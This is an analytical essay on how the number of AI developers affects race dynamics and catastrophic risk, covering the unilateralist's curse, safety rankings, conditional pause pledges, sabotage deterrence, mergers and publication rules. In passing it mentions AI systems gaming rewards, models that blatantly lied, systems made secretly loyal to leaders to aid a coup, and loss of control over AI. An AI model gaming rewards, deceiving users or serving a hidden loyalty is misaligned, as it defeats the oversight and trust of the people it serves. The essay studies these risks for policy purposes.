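Real developers probably fall between the extremes. Most use reinforcement learning, which rewards a system during training for getting the desired results, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. A flaw in a shared method reduces the number of separate ways to fail. But it also makes it unlikely that, when one system fails, any rival will have a sound system to help contain it.

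The total risk grows with each additional year, as it does with each additional developer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several possible catastrophes, including loss of control over AI, its misuse by whoever controls it, and a war to stop a rival from getting it. These scenarios rest on different assumptions, and some could happen long after the first AGI. If each developer adds a 2 percent risk per year, two developers over five years create the same 18 percent total risk as ten developers in one year. Ten developers over five years create a 64 percent risk.

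### When well-meaning developers disagree

The problem remains even when every developer means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member wants what is best for all and acts only if it thinks the step would do more good than harm. Because any member can act alone, whether the step is taken depends on the most optimistic member's judgment. The larger the group, the more likely that member is to be badly mistaken.

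Let V be the true value of the step, and let each actor's estimate equal V plus a random error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, the chance that at least one of N actors goes ahead is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose that actors' errors in judging a step's value are independent and follow a bell curve, and that the step is harmful, with a true value one standard deviation below zero. A single actor goes ahead with probability 16 percent. The probability that at least one actor goes ahead is 58 percent with five actors and 82 percent with ten.

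| Actors | Independent errors | Half of the variance in errors is common to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 25% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% |

The second column matters because AI developers read the same research and may make the same mistakes. The curse is also weaker when a step is plainly bad, and strongest when careful people could judge it either way. If a step's true value is two standard deviations below zero, the chance that at least one of ten independent actors goes ahead is only 21 percent.

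The same reasoning applies in reverse when every party must consent. If any one party can block a treaty, the party most pessimistic about it decides whether it passes. Having many competitors may therefore lead to both too many risky releases and too few agreements to prevent them.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors pool their evidence, defer to a law or a majority vote, or require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it, which they can do without talking to one another. If true values vary around zero as much as errors do, two actors should each go ahead only when their estimate is above 0.54, and four should wait for an estimate of about 1. American microbiologists collectively stopped research on recombinant DNA in 1974 until a conference the next year produced guidelines. National laws help less with a technology that many countries are developing, because the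 country with the most favorable view of it is the most likely to allow it.

One objection is that unilateral action has often been good for the world. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his peers would presumably have opposed the leak. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their concession about history to reject the argument. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have put so much pressure on dissenters that a bias towards acting alone was a useful correction. That correction is probably less useful for AI companies, which are under commercial pressure to release their models.

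### Publishing weights as one actor's choice for all

Publishing a model's weights closely fits the unilateralist's curse, because any company with a strong model can do it alone. A company that withholds a model can still publish it later, but it can't take back weights it has already published. Mistakes are more harmful when they can't be undone, which is a reason to wait when the evidence is evenly balanced.

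Bostrom and colleagues describe a nuclear precedent. Until the late 1970s, the few governments that knew how a hydrogen bomb worked all kept the mechanism secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced it together and published it because they thought secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite. Readers still needed plutonium, uranium and a large industry to build a bomb, whereas someone who downloads an AI model needs only suitable computers to run it.

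Publication also benefits outside researchers, who can examine the model, and users, who do not have to depend on one supplier. If a release would do more good than harm, having many potential publishers makes it likely that one of them will go ahead. The case for restricting publication therefore depends on what each model can do. A rule that covered only companies already inclined to be careful would do little, because others could still publish equally capable models.

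### Whether careless developers win

If precautions take time, a developer that skips them is more likely to win. Suppose a developer's speed is the sum of its ability and its carelessness, which are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The winner is then, on average, 0.4 standard deviations more careless than the average developer when two compete, 0.8 when five compete and 1.1 when ten compete. If carelessness accounts for only a tenth of the variance in speed, these figures fall to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5.

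More contenders make the effect stronger because winning a larger race takes a more extreme mix of capability and carelessness. But the calculation assumes that more capable developers are no more careful than less capable ones. In the Armstrong model, when each team knows only its own capability, the more capable teams choose more safety and still win, so the winner is more careful than the average team.

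Customers may also punish carelessness. In the model by Cimpeanu and colleagues, companies divide market income in proportion to their speed, but a company caught neglecting safety may earn nothing that round. If an unsafe company moves 1.5 times as fast as its one safe rival, it gets 60 percent of the income instead of 50. A one-in-six chance of being caught and losing that income cancels the gain, if precautions cost nothing. The risk of being caught deters companies less when most of the reward comes at the end of the race.

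Helping a careful developer does not always improve safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) examines government subsidies that make computing power cheaper for one developer. Supporting a developer much more safety-conscious than its rivals can reduce the danger, depending on how the developers' risks combine, but supporting one that is only somewhat more careful can be harmful. If developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less careful one, because the more careful one will give up less safety to keep pace.

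### How companies compare

The latest broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to June 3. The scores use the American grade scale, where an A is 4 and a C is 2. "Existential safety" refers to preparations against catastrophes that could threaten all of humanity.

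| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety | Overall grade in winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | D |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

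Six of the companies in this ranking also had scores on Epoch's capability index in June, and their order was almost the same on both, so the ranking does not suggest that carelessness wins races. The leaders can afford larger safety teams, which may explain part of the pattern. If so, any advantage from carelessness would show up only among companies with similar resources.

The grades also reward openness. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, which only five of the nine did. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, and the institute itself campaigns for slower AI development. A company that does careful work in private would score badly, although outsiders have no good way to confirm such work.

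Even so, some differences between companies are substantial. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking the results of its danger tests to release decisions. It reports that Mistral's leaders play down extreme risks, and it advises DeepSeek to publish a full safety framework. The three failing companies come from the United States, Europe and China, so stricter rules in one region would not cover all of them.

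### Spending a lead on safety

A careless developer endangers others only if it is near the front of AI development or can copy those who are. A 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including several projects run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of the 72 could have trained a frontier model. DeepSeek and Mistral are also behind the leaders, while xAI has enough computing power to be a more serious worry.

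The condition becomes less reassuring over time, because published models let a follower start close behind the leaders, and better algorithms may eventually let people build dangerous systems on widely available hardware. A follower's lag therefore mainly gives careful developers time to prepare.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended that the United States build a large lead and then "cash in" part of it. A leader that reaches a dangerous level of capability six months before anyone else can pause for almost six months to test its system and correct faults, and still be first. The plan becomes harder with more contenders. If each developer's finishing time is random and averages 24 months, as in the exponential case described earlier, the chance that the leader is at least six months ahead is 78 percent with one rival, 37 percent with four and 11 percent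 with nine.

A leader that has time may not use it well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that Aschenbrenner assumed the American government would make safety a priority, and that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without going to war. The leader's pause also protects the world only until the next developer catches up. By then the leader must have shared what it learned, built defences against a faulty rival system, or found a way to stop the rival.

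### Weakest links and best shots

Whether one careful developer can protect the rest depends on how developers' contributions to safety combine. Economists usually assume that the supply of a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it, is the sum of individual contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other cases. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, as the lowest stretch of a dyke determines how well it holds back a flood. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when one laboratory discovers a vaccine.

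AI safety includes both best-shot and weakest-link goods. Knowledge of how to make systems safe is close to a best-shot good, because one developer's discovery can help all the others. Keeping a dangerous capability away from criminals is close to a weakest-link good, because they will use whichever model has the poorest safeguards. Avoiding accidents fits neither case exactly. If nine developers each have a 2 percent risk of an accident and one has a 20 percent risk, cutting the careless developer's risk by one percentage point lowers the total risk by 0.8 points, while the same cut by a careful developer lowers it by 0.7. The careless developer matters most because it has far more risk to remove, but the others' precautions still reduce the total.

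People tend to undersupply best-shot goods because each can leave the work to someone else. Hirshleifer shows that they undersupply weakest-link goods less, because anyone who shirks lowers the level for everyone, including themselves. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed both predictions with paid participants.

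Weakest-link goods, whose level is set by the lowest contribution, are harder to sustain in larger groups. In 1990 the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment in which everyone's pay depended on the lowest effort in the group, and choosing a higher effort cost a player money. Groups of 14 to 16 people soon fell to the lowest level, while most pairs who kept the same partner reached the highest. In a large group, each person had reason to fear that somebody would do little, and so did little too. Two superpowers may be able to hold each other to a high standard that a dozen companies could not sustain without enforcement.

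Having many contenders is less of an obstacle to producing safety knowledge. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) describes how a powerful state might pay for this kind of public good alone, because it gains enough to justify the cost whatever others do. However, some safety methods also make AI systems more capable, so states may want to keep them secret.

Better knowledge might also fail to stop a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, if the hazard rises in proportion to how far firms are ahead of safety research, they can still end up racing even when that research advances almost as fast as development possibly could. Someone still has to persuade or compel each developer to use what others have learned.

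### Promises that depend on rivals

Several companies once promised to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped such pledges, and that some now make them depend on what competitors do. The institute advises Anthropic to reverse its change in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments.

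Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI could relax its own requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision, and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

Whether this is reasonable depends on the type of danger. If a rival's model already gives criminals the same help, a company achieves little by refusing to provide it, and strict safeguards may only drive honest customers away. That argument applies to weakest-link dangers but not to accidents, because a second careless developer adds its own chance of losing control of a system. If nine developers raised their risk from 2 to 5 percent in response to a tenth at 20 percent, the chance of at least one accident would rise from 33 to 50 percent. With only two developers,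 the same response would raise it from 22 to 24 percent.

Such clauses are also more likely to take effect when a company has more rivals. If each rival independently has a 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous system without safeguards, the chance that at least one will do so and trigger the clause rises from 10 percent with one rival to 61 percent with nine.

The companies' support for a pause has similar conditions. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support it. The Future of Life Institute notes that each wanted well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together on identical terms that others could verify. None offered to stop first. These conditions protect a careful company from falling behind, but they also mean a single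 refusal can keep everyone else from stopping.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, accuses companies of planning to release systems even when doing so is "demonstrably unsafe". Their frameworks may still restrain them when no rival has abandoned its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence on whether leading developers' voluntary measures work over the long term.

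### Stopping a careless developer by threatening sabotage

A government can restrain a careless company on its own territory, as Washington did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, but it has no such authority over a foreign company. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects.

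Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state rushing to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at almost every mental task, would endanger its rivals. It could lose control of the system, in which case everyone could suffer, or keep control and dominate the rest. Rivals would therefore have a reason to disrupt the project, first with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if necessary, with physical attacks on its data centres. Expecting this, no state would try for a monopoly. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

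To keep it stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, let others see into their data centres, and build those centres far from cities. They also want to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, whom the threat of sabotage would not deter.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. But that threat was to retaliate after an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the harm, when the evidence may be unclear. Closer precedents are the preventive attacks considered in the early nuclear age. Hendrycks and colleagues mention two that never took place, a strike on the Soviet Union proposed by the philosopher Bertrand Russell and an attack to cripple China's nuclear programme that Americans considered in the early 1960s.

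*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives two reasons to doubt that the threat would be credible. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless computing. The paper says either country might still take that risk to avoid a decisive disadvantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. An obvious, rapid acceleration in a rival's AI progress would make an attack more likely.

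More contenders create further difficulties:

- Covert sabotage, like a breach of an agreement, is harder to trace when there are more than two powers, and a state that expects to escape blame has less to fear from attacking.
- A saboteur has to stop every dangerous project, not just one. If each attempt independently has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance of stopping two projects is 81 percent, and the chance of stopping ten is 35 percent.
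- Any of several alarmed states could attack on a mistaken judgement, which is the unilateralist's curse again. Alternatively, each might leave the danger and expense to another, since one successful attack would protect them all.

A defender of the proposal could reply that its parties are states, not companies. If the United States and China were each held responsible for every developer in its territory, there would again be two main parties, and both would have a strong reason to restrain their own careless companies. Few other countries have enough large data centres to train a frontier model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing to AGI, accept that carefully designed deterrence might help.

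This reply works best for deliberate attempts to gain a monopoly with a huge data centre. It works less well for a developer that believes its system is safe, because it does not expect to provoke anyone. Sabotage also cannot recall a published model that thousands of people have already copied.

### Two careless superpowers would have been enough

Two actors were enough to make the Cold War dangerous. In November 1979, American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Either government could have started a nuclear war by mistake, however careful the other was.

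Suppose, for illustration, that each superpower had a 1 percent chance per year of starting a nuclear war by accident. Over the 42 years from the first Soviet test to the Soviet collapse, the chance of at least one such war would have been 88 percent with five equally careless superpowers, but already 57 percent with only two.

The superpowers also traded safety for speed. They kept missiles ready to launch within minutes, which protected against a surprise attack but left less time to recognise a false alarm. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system could automate part of the decision to retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats this system as a precedent for giving AI a role in launching nuclear weapons, which might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind.

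A government can also accept a danger it knows about. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that nuclear war was preferable to defeat by communism. They fear that officials in an AI race might similarly accept a more than 10 percent risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was to fall behind.

A nuclear accident, however, would have become a catastrophe only if someone launched a weapon, and a small number of identifiable people controlled that decision. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban crisis, so that each could explain an alarming event before the other reacted. An AI system could cause harm during testing or internal use, before any government had made a decision. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 would help only if the company responsible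 noticed the problem and told its government in time.

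## Proposals to change the number of contenders

Governments can try to change developers' behavior or their number. Merging companies would lower the number, while creating a public developer would raise it. Requiring developers to publish their research would let them all work from the same knowledge, so none could get far ahead. Middle powers could pool their resources to build a frontier model or to bargain with those who already have one.

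### Merging American developers into one project

In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues for a state takeover, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes state control. State ownership would not necessarily reduce the number of contenders, because a government could own five laboratories and let them compete.

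In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Davidson and Hadshar consider a true merger, in which only one Western project would carry out pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The government would either combine the existing projects or close all but the leading one.

In most race models, merging each country's projects into one would reduce the risk of disaster. If five American companies and one Chinese project became one project in each country, the risk in the simplest version of the Armstrong model would fall from 83 to 50 percent, at e = 1 and μ = 1. But that risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, so the merger would help less if it made the teams more hostile. If the six original teams had an enmity of one third and the two national projects had an enmity of 1, the risk would be 50 percent before and after. Two governments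 that each fear domination by the other may well be more hostile than companies competing for customers.

Polborn (2025) predicts that reducing the number of contenders from five to two would increase the danger, and that only a monopoly would remove it. In his model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of risk-taking can last. A merger that absorbed the most reckless company might therefore do more good than a merger of several careful companies.

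Davidson and Hadshar expect a single project to reduce domestic racing, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could restrain racing between separate companies. Companies also have some incentive to compete on safety, for example by exposing faults in a rival's systems.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A merged American project would have more chips, which could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution. Parrack estimates that even if China merged its projects too, the leading American project's advantage in computing power would rise from about 3.5 to one to nine to one. But bureaucracy might slow the American project, and China might steal more American technology or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it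 politically difficult to pause, however long its lead.

Security is the most practical argument for a merger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to protect model weights from a determined state without government help. One critic of Davidson and Hadshar's essay supposed that a spy has a 50 percent chance of stealing the weights of a single project, but only a 33 percent chance for each of three smaller ones. If the three risks are independent, the chance that at least one project loses its weights is 70 percent. Three projects would be as secure as one only if the chance of theft from each was below 21 percent.

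Davidson and Hadshar reply that a single project might provoke earlier and more serious attacks, and might also employ more people who could leak. They think the US government could protect two to five projects at the second-highest level of RAND's five-level security scale, or perhaps the highest. If that is good enough, the extra security from merging them would be worth little.

They consider concentrated power the biggest drawback of a single project. It would have no competitor able to expose misconduct, and it would face less commercial pressure to sell its best systems to others. Its leaders could more easily make those systems secretly loyal to them, which would make a coup easier. A government could limit the project to pre-training and safety tests, and require it to share its models with companies that adapt and sell them. But these limits would depend on the government's willingness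 to keep them, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive.

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but call this very uncertain. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many others' estimates, and a higher estimate would strengthen the case for merging. They also think that how well projects are run matters more than whether there is one or several.

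Merging the American and Chinese efforts into one global project would address the rivalry between the two countries, which American regulation cannot do. But it would lose much of the security benefit, because each government would have people inside the project who could pass knowledge to a secret national programme. Davidson and Hadshar consider such a merger very unlikely.

### Why a state-led race could defeat its purpose

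A national project would be more dangerous if its purpose were to win a race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that if both are true, a race would endanger the country that started it.

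A rival government would see the project as a threat to its survival, so it might attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways to avoid this danger:

- Rivals do not realise what superintelligence could do. In that case they are not racing, and there is no need to race them.
- The project stays secret. That is unlikely, because it would need enormous amounts of electricity and equipment.
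- Rivals expect to win themselves. The race must then be close, which leaves no lead to spend on safety.

Better security does not solve the problem, because a rival that cannot steal the project's research has more reason to attack. If the rival can steal the research, the project gains little or no lead.

A state that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. Gaining an advantage over every other military probably requires very rapid progress, because slower progress would give rivals time to catch up. But rapid progress would leave little time to develop methods of control. If the state did control its AI, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country that their country had over others, and they could use it to end the democracy the project was meant to defend.

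A government may still race if it distrusts its rival. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 percent chance that China will build a system if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races.

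They illustrate it with a game in which both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is at least as good as racing if

10p ≥ 2p + (1 − p), so p ≥ 1/9

With these payoffs, an 11 percent chance that the rival will hold back is enough to make restraint worthwhile. Katzke and Futerman consider only two states. With more states, if a single racer were enough to remove the benefit of restraint for all of them, each state would need an 11 percent chance that every other state would hold back. If the others decide independently, each must have a 33 percent chance of holding back when there are three states and a 64 percent chance when there are six. Extra contenders therefore make trust harder to establish even when everyone would prefer restraint.

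Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept many of the racers' assumptions but still conclude that racing is generally in nobody's interest. Both arguments are stronger against a race than against a merger. A merged project could move slowly, and a rival that feared American superintelligence would have as much reason to attack a private data centre as a public one.

Katzke and Futerman are probably too hopeful about verification. They expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy, and expect inspectors to be able to tell it from civilian AI. But frontier developers now train their most capable systems in the same kinds of data centres that serve ordinary customers.

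### A cautious public developer

A government could instead start its own developer and instruct it to put safety ahead of speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a cautious public developer can sometimes improve welfare. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that in their model, when one developer credibly commits to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too. Such a commitment might be easier for a public project with a legal mandate than for a company whose investors could demand a change of course.

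Gan's formulas give a less favourable result. Suppose a public developer joins his three racing labs, brings a hazard of its own, and puts 10 percent of its computing power into capability research while the others start at 50 percent. It would finish about ten months after them and have roughly a 13 percent chance of winning the prize. Each rival's racing hurdle would fall only from 8.3 to 8.2 percent, so the rivals would hardly slow down, and the added hazard would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 80 percent.

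If the government took over one of the three existing labs and imposed the same 10 percent limit, the probability would fall to 68 percent. Making an existing contender more cautious is therefore better in this model than adding a cautious one. The calculation assumes that a public developer would spend only 5 percent of its computing power on safety, like its rivals. A real one could spend far more and share what it learned, but a laboratory that did only safety research could do the same without becoming a contender.

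In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources make AGI safer only when there are few firms. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Supporting firms without limiting their number could make AGI less safe, and each public entrant adds another competitor. Nobody knows how many firms are too many in practice.

Switzerland is advancing a similar model of public AI, according to the University of Chicago's article. Swiss public institutions released an open model called Apertus in 2025, but it was well behind the most advanced models. A project like this can serve researchers and public services, but it puts little pressure on the leading companies to slow down.

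### Publishing every finding at once

In Gan's model, publication could achieve what a merger would without changing who owns the companies. Suppose that every lab publishes each discovery about capabilities immediately. All of them then work from one shared frontier, with two effects:

- When a lab makes progress, its rivals advance equally. Its chance of winning the prize stays at 1/N, so speed brings no competitive advantage.
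- A lab's research raises the danger at every lab and brings forward everyone's arrival in the same proportion. The lab therefore weighs the full danger against the full benefit of arriving sooner, as a common rule would.

The labs would slow down until another month of delay reduced the danger by only r, the monthly discount rate. In the three-lab example, the average share of computing power spent on capability research would fall from 50 percent to 0.06 percent. If the prize for speed were removed but each lab kept its own frontier, the share would fall only to 0.33 percent, because each lab would still ignore the danger it created for the others.

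According to Gan, real publication falls short of this ideal because labs publish late, keep some research private, and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

Publishing discoveries after a delay would limit a lab's lead, but labs would still gain by getting ahead. If labs published everything after three months and made the same discoveries in the same order, a lab one month ahead would keep its whole advantage, because its rivals would already know everything it had published. A lab with the maximum lead of three months would have odds of beating each rival about 1.25 times those in a level race. A lab can also gain an advantage by publishing nothing, since it can use everyone else's findings and keep its own secret. A publication rule would therefore need enforcement as much as a speed limit would.

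Open-weight releases are a poor substitute for the kind of publication Gan has in mind. A company can release a finished model without revealing how it trained it, and keep a better one for itself. The release still lets other companies start close to the frontier, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Complete publication by a fixed group of labs would reduce racing. Open-weight releases share only part of a lab's work, but with the whole world, so they can add contenders while the race continues. They also spread dangerous capabilities, and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are public.

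### Pooling by middle powers

Middle powers could combine their resources to create a new contender, but to match OpenAI alone they would have to divert most of the AI chips outside the United States and China from other uses. Epoch estimates that countries other than these two have about 18 percent of the AI compute added since 2022, and that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025. If a coalition could spare a tenth of its members' chips, it would have less than 2 percent of the total.

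Many advocates of cooperation accept this limit. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match American or Chinese capabilities, but that several working together could preserve some freedom of choice. Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) recommends partnerships that combine different strengths. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* calls for Britain and Canada to cooperate on putting AI to use, since both lack scale.

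Some forms of cooperation would strengthen existing contenders. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for national AI strategies and suggests that middle powers could work with laboratories such as Google DeepMind or DeepSeek on smaller, cheaper models. These might meet many local needs, but the countries using them would still depend on a foreign developer for the underlying technology.

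Canada has been especially active. Hogg's *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (2026) treats the country's AI alliance with Germany as an example for similar countries. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026), Canada has given up comprehensive AI legislation in favour of building its own capacity, passing narrower laws and joining coalitions on particular issues. Before a Canada-EU summit in Montreal, Tapscott's *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026) supported a charter for cooperation among middle powers.

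A coalition of middle powers could use its influence to learn about AI that the leading companies have not released. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*, urges Canada and the EU to demand this information together. Their demand would matter to the race even if neither built a frontier model, because hidden capabilities make pacing agreements harder to sustain. The information would help most if the middle powers could tell each superpower whether the other was keeping an agreement, but both superpowers would have to trust those reports.

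Britain already has some access through its AI Security Institute, which has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to test their models. The institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. In April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said other countries wanted to learn from this work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. However, a company that agreed to share a model could later refuse, so a coalition would have a stronger position if it could withhold something in return. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips.

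### The case for many contenders

Having more contenders makes it harder for any one to dominate. Competitors can expose each other's misconduct, and customers can leave a company that abuses its position. A supporter of consolidation could respond that a few strong rivals provide most of this protection. Davidson later wrote that he had become more worried about racing, and that two projects were probably better than one or six.

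Allowing two projects is a difficult compromise, though. The second contender provides the most valuable check on power because it ends the monopoly, but in the Armstrong model it also adds more risk than the next three contenders combined. Whether to allow it depends on how someone weighs the risk of tyranny against the risk of an accident, and the race models don't include tyranny.

More developers also try more approaches. Critics of Davidson and Hadshar's essay disagreed about whether nuclear fusion is a warning against central planning. One argued that funding was concentrated on tokamaks, a type of doughnut-shaped reactor, for about half a century while other designs received too little. Another replied that fusion was hard anyway, and that recent progress came from better magnets, electronics and manufacturing. Even if central planning slowed fusion, a similar delay to AI might give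 safety research time to catch up. Davidson objects that bureaucracy would also make a centralized AI project less competent at reducing the danger.

The argument for variety is stronger for safety research. Davidson thinks one responsible laboratory could change everyone's behaviour by finding a reliable way to align advanced AI with human intentions, or by proving that ordinary training produces systems that seek power. If each project independently had a 40 percent chance of solving the problem, two projects would have a 64 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

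| What safety requires | One project | Five projects |
|---|---|---|
| At least one project succeeds | 40% | 92% |
| Every project succeeds | 40% | 1% |

Five projects are much better than one if a single success protects everyone, but much worse if a single failure is enough for a catastrophe. Davidson thinks the first case describes AI today and for the next few years, but that the second may become more accurate once AI systems can design weapons that could end the world.

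One critic of the essay considers the second case more realistic because destruction is easier than defence. He argues that a safe system built three months before a dangerous one may not be able to prevent a disaster. He also doubts that companies would share valuable discoveries with their rivals. Davidson answers that a company could use even a private solution to check other companies' systems, and that customers have a selfish reason to prefer AI that obeys them. Both men became less confident in customer pressure after companies released models that blatantly lied and people kept using them.

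Davidson also worries more about a misaligned system with no rivals than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems, which might detect an attack and help stop it. This protection fails if all the systems share a flaw. It also requires the other systems to have comparable power, so many weak developers behind one leader would provide little protection.

### Binding the contenders instead of merging them

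A common rule can reduce racing without reducing the number of contenders. In Gan's model, a single lab would behave the same way as three labs under the best common rule. With N labs, the racing hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π. With one lab, the hurdle is r, which is also where the best common rule stops.

| Arrangement in Gan's model | Research share | Length of the dangerous period | Probability of catastrophe |
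|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under the best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One lab | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If each lab's own hazard stays the same regardless of how many labs there are, a single lab is slightly safer than three labs under a common rule, with a risk of about 4 percent. That difference is small compared with how much safer either arrangement is than a race. A merger that left two labs racing would be far worse than a common rule for all three.

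The critic who worried about theft argued that rules strict enough to work would amount to centralisation, because one authority would decide who could train which models. Davidson does not count this as centralisation, because the authority could refuse permission to train a model but would not own the model or control how companies used it. Several organisations would still have the skill to notice if the authority or one of the companies abused its power.

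A rule can also limit a leader's advantage directly. Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring the leading company to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute, a measure that counts both computing power and better algorithms. The second rule would allow a much larger gap than the one between the leading companies today. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, a tenfold gap would represent about 20 months of growth, or less if algorithms also improved.

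Neither an American merger nor an American rule would bind China. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a proposal for an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. The cartel would restrain existing contenders across borders without merging them, but its members would still have to detect cheating.

A merger would remove the need to inspect domestic rivals, but it would be harder to reverse than a rule. A government can tighten or repeal a rule as it learns more, and can still merge the companies if the rule fails. Once it has put the companies' staff, chips and model weights under one management, it would struggle to recreate independent competitors.
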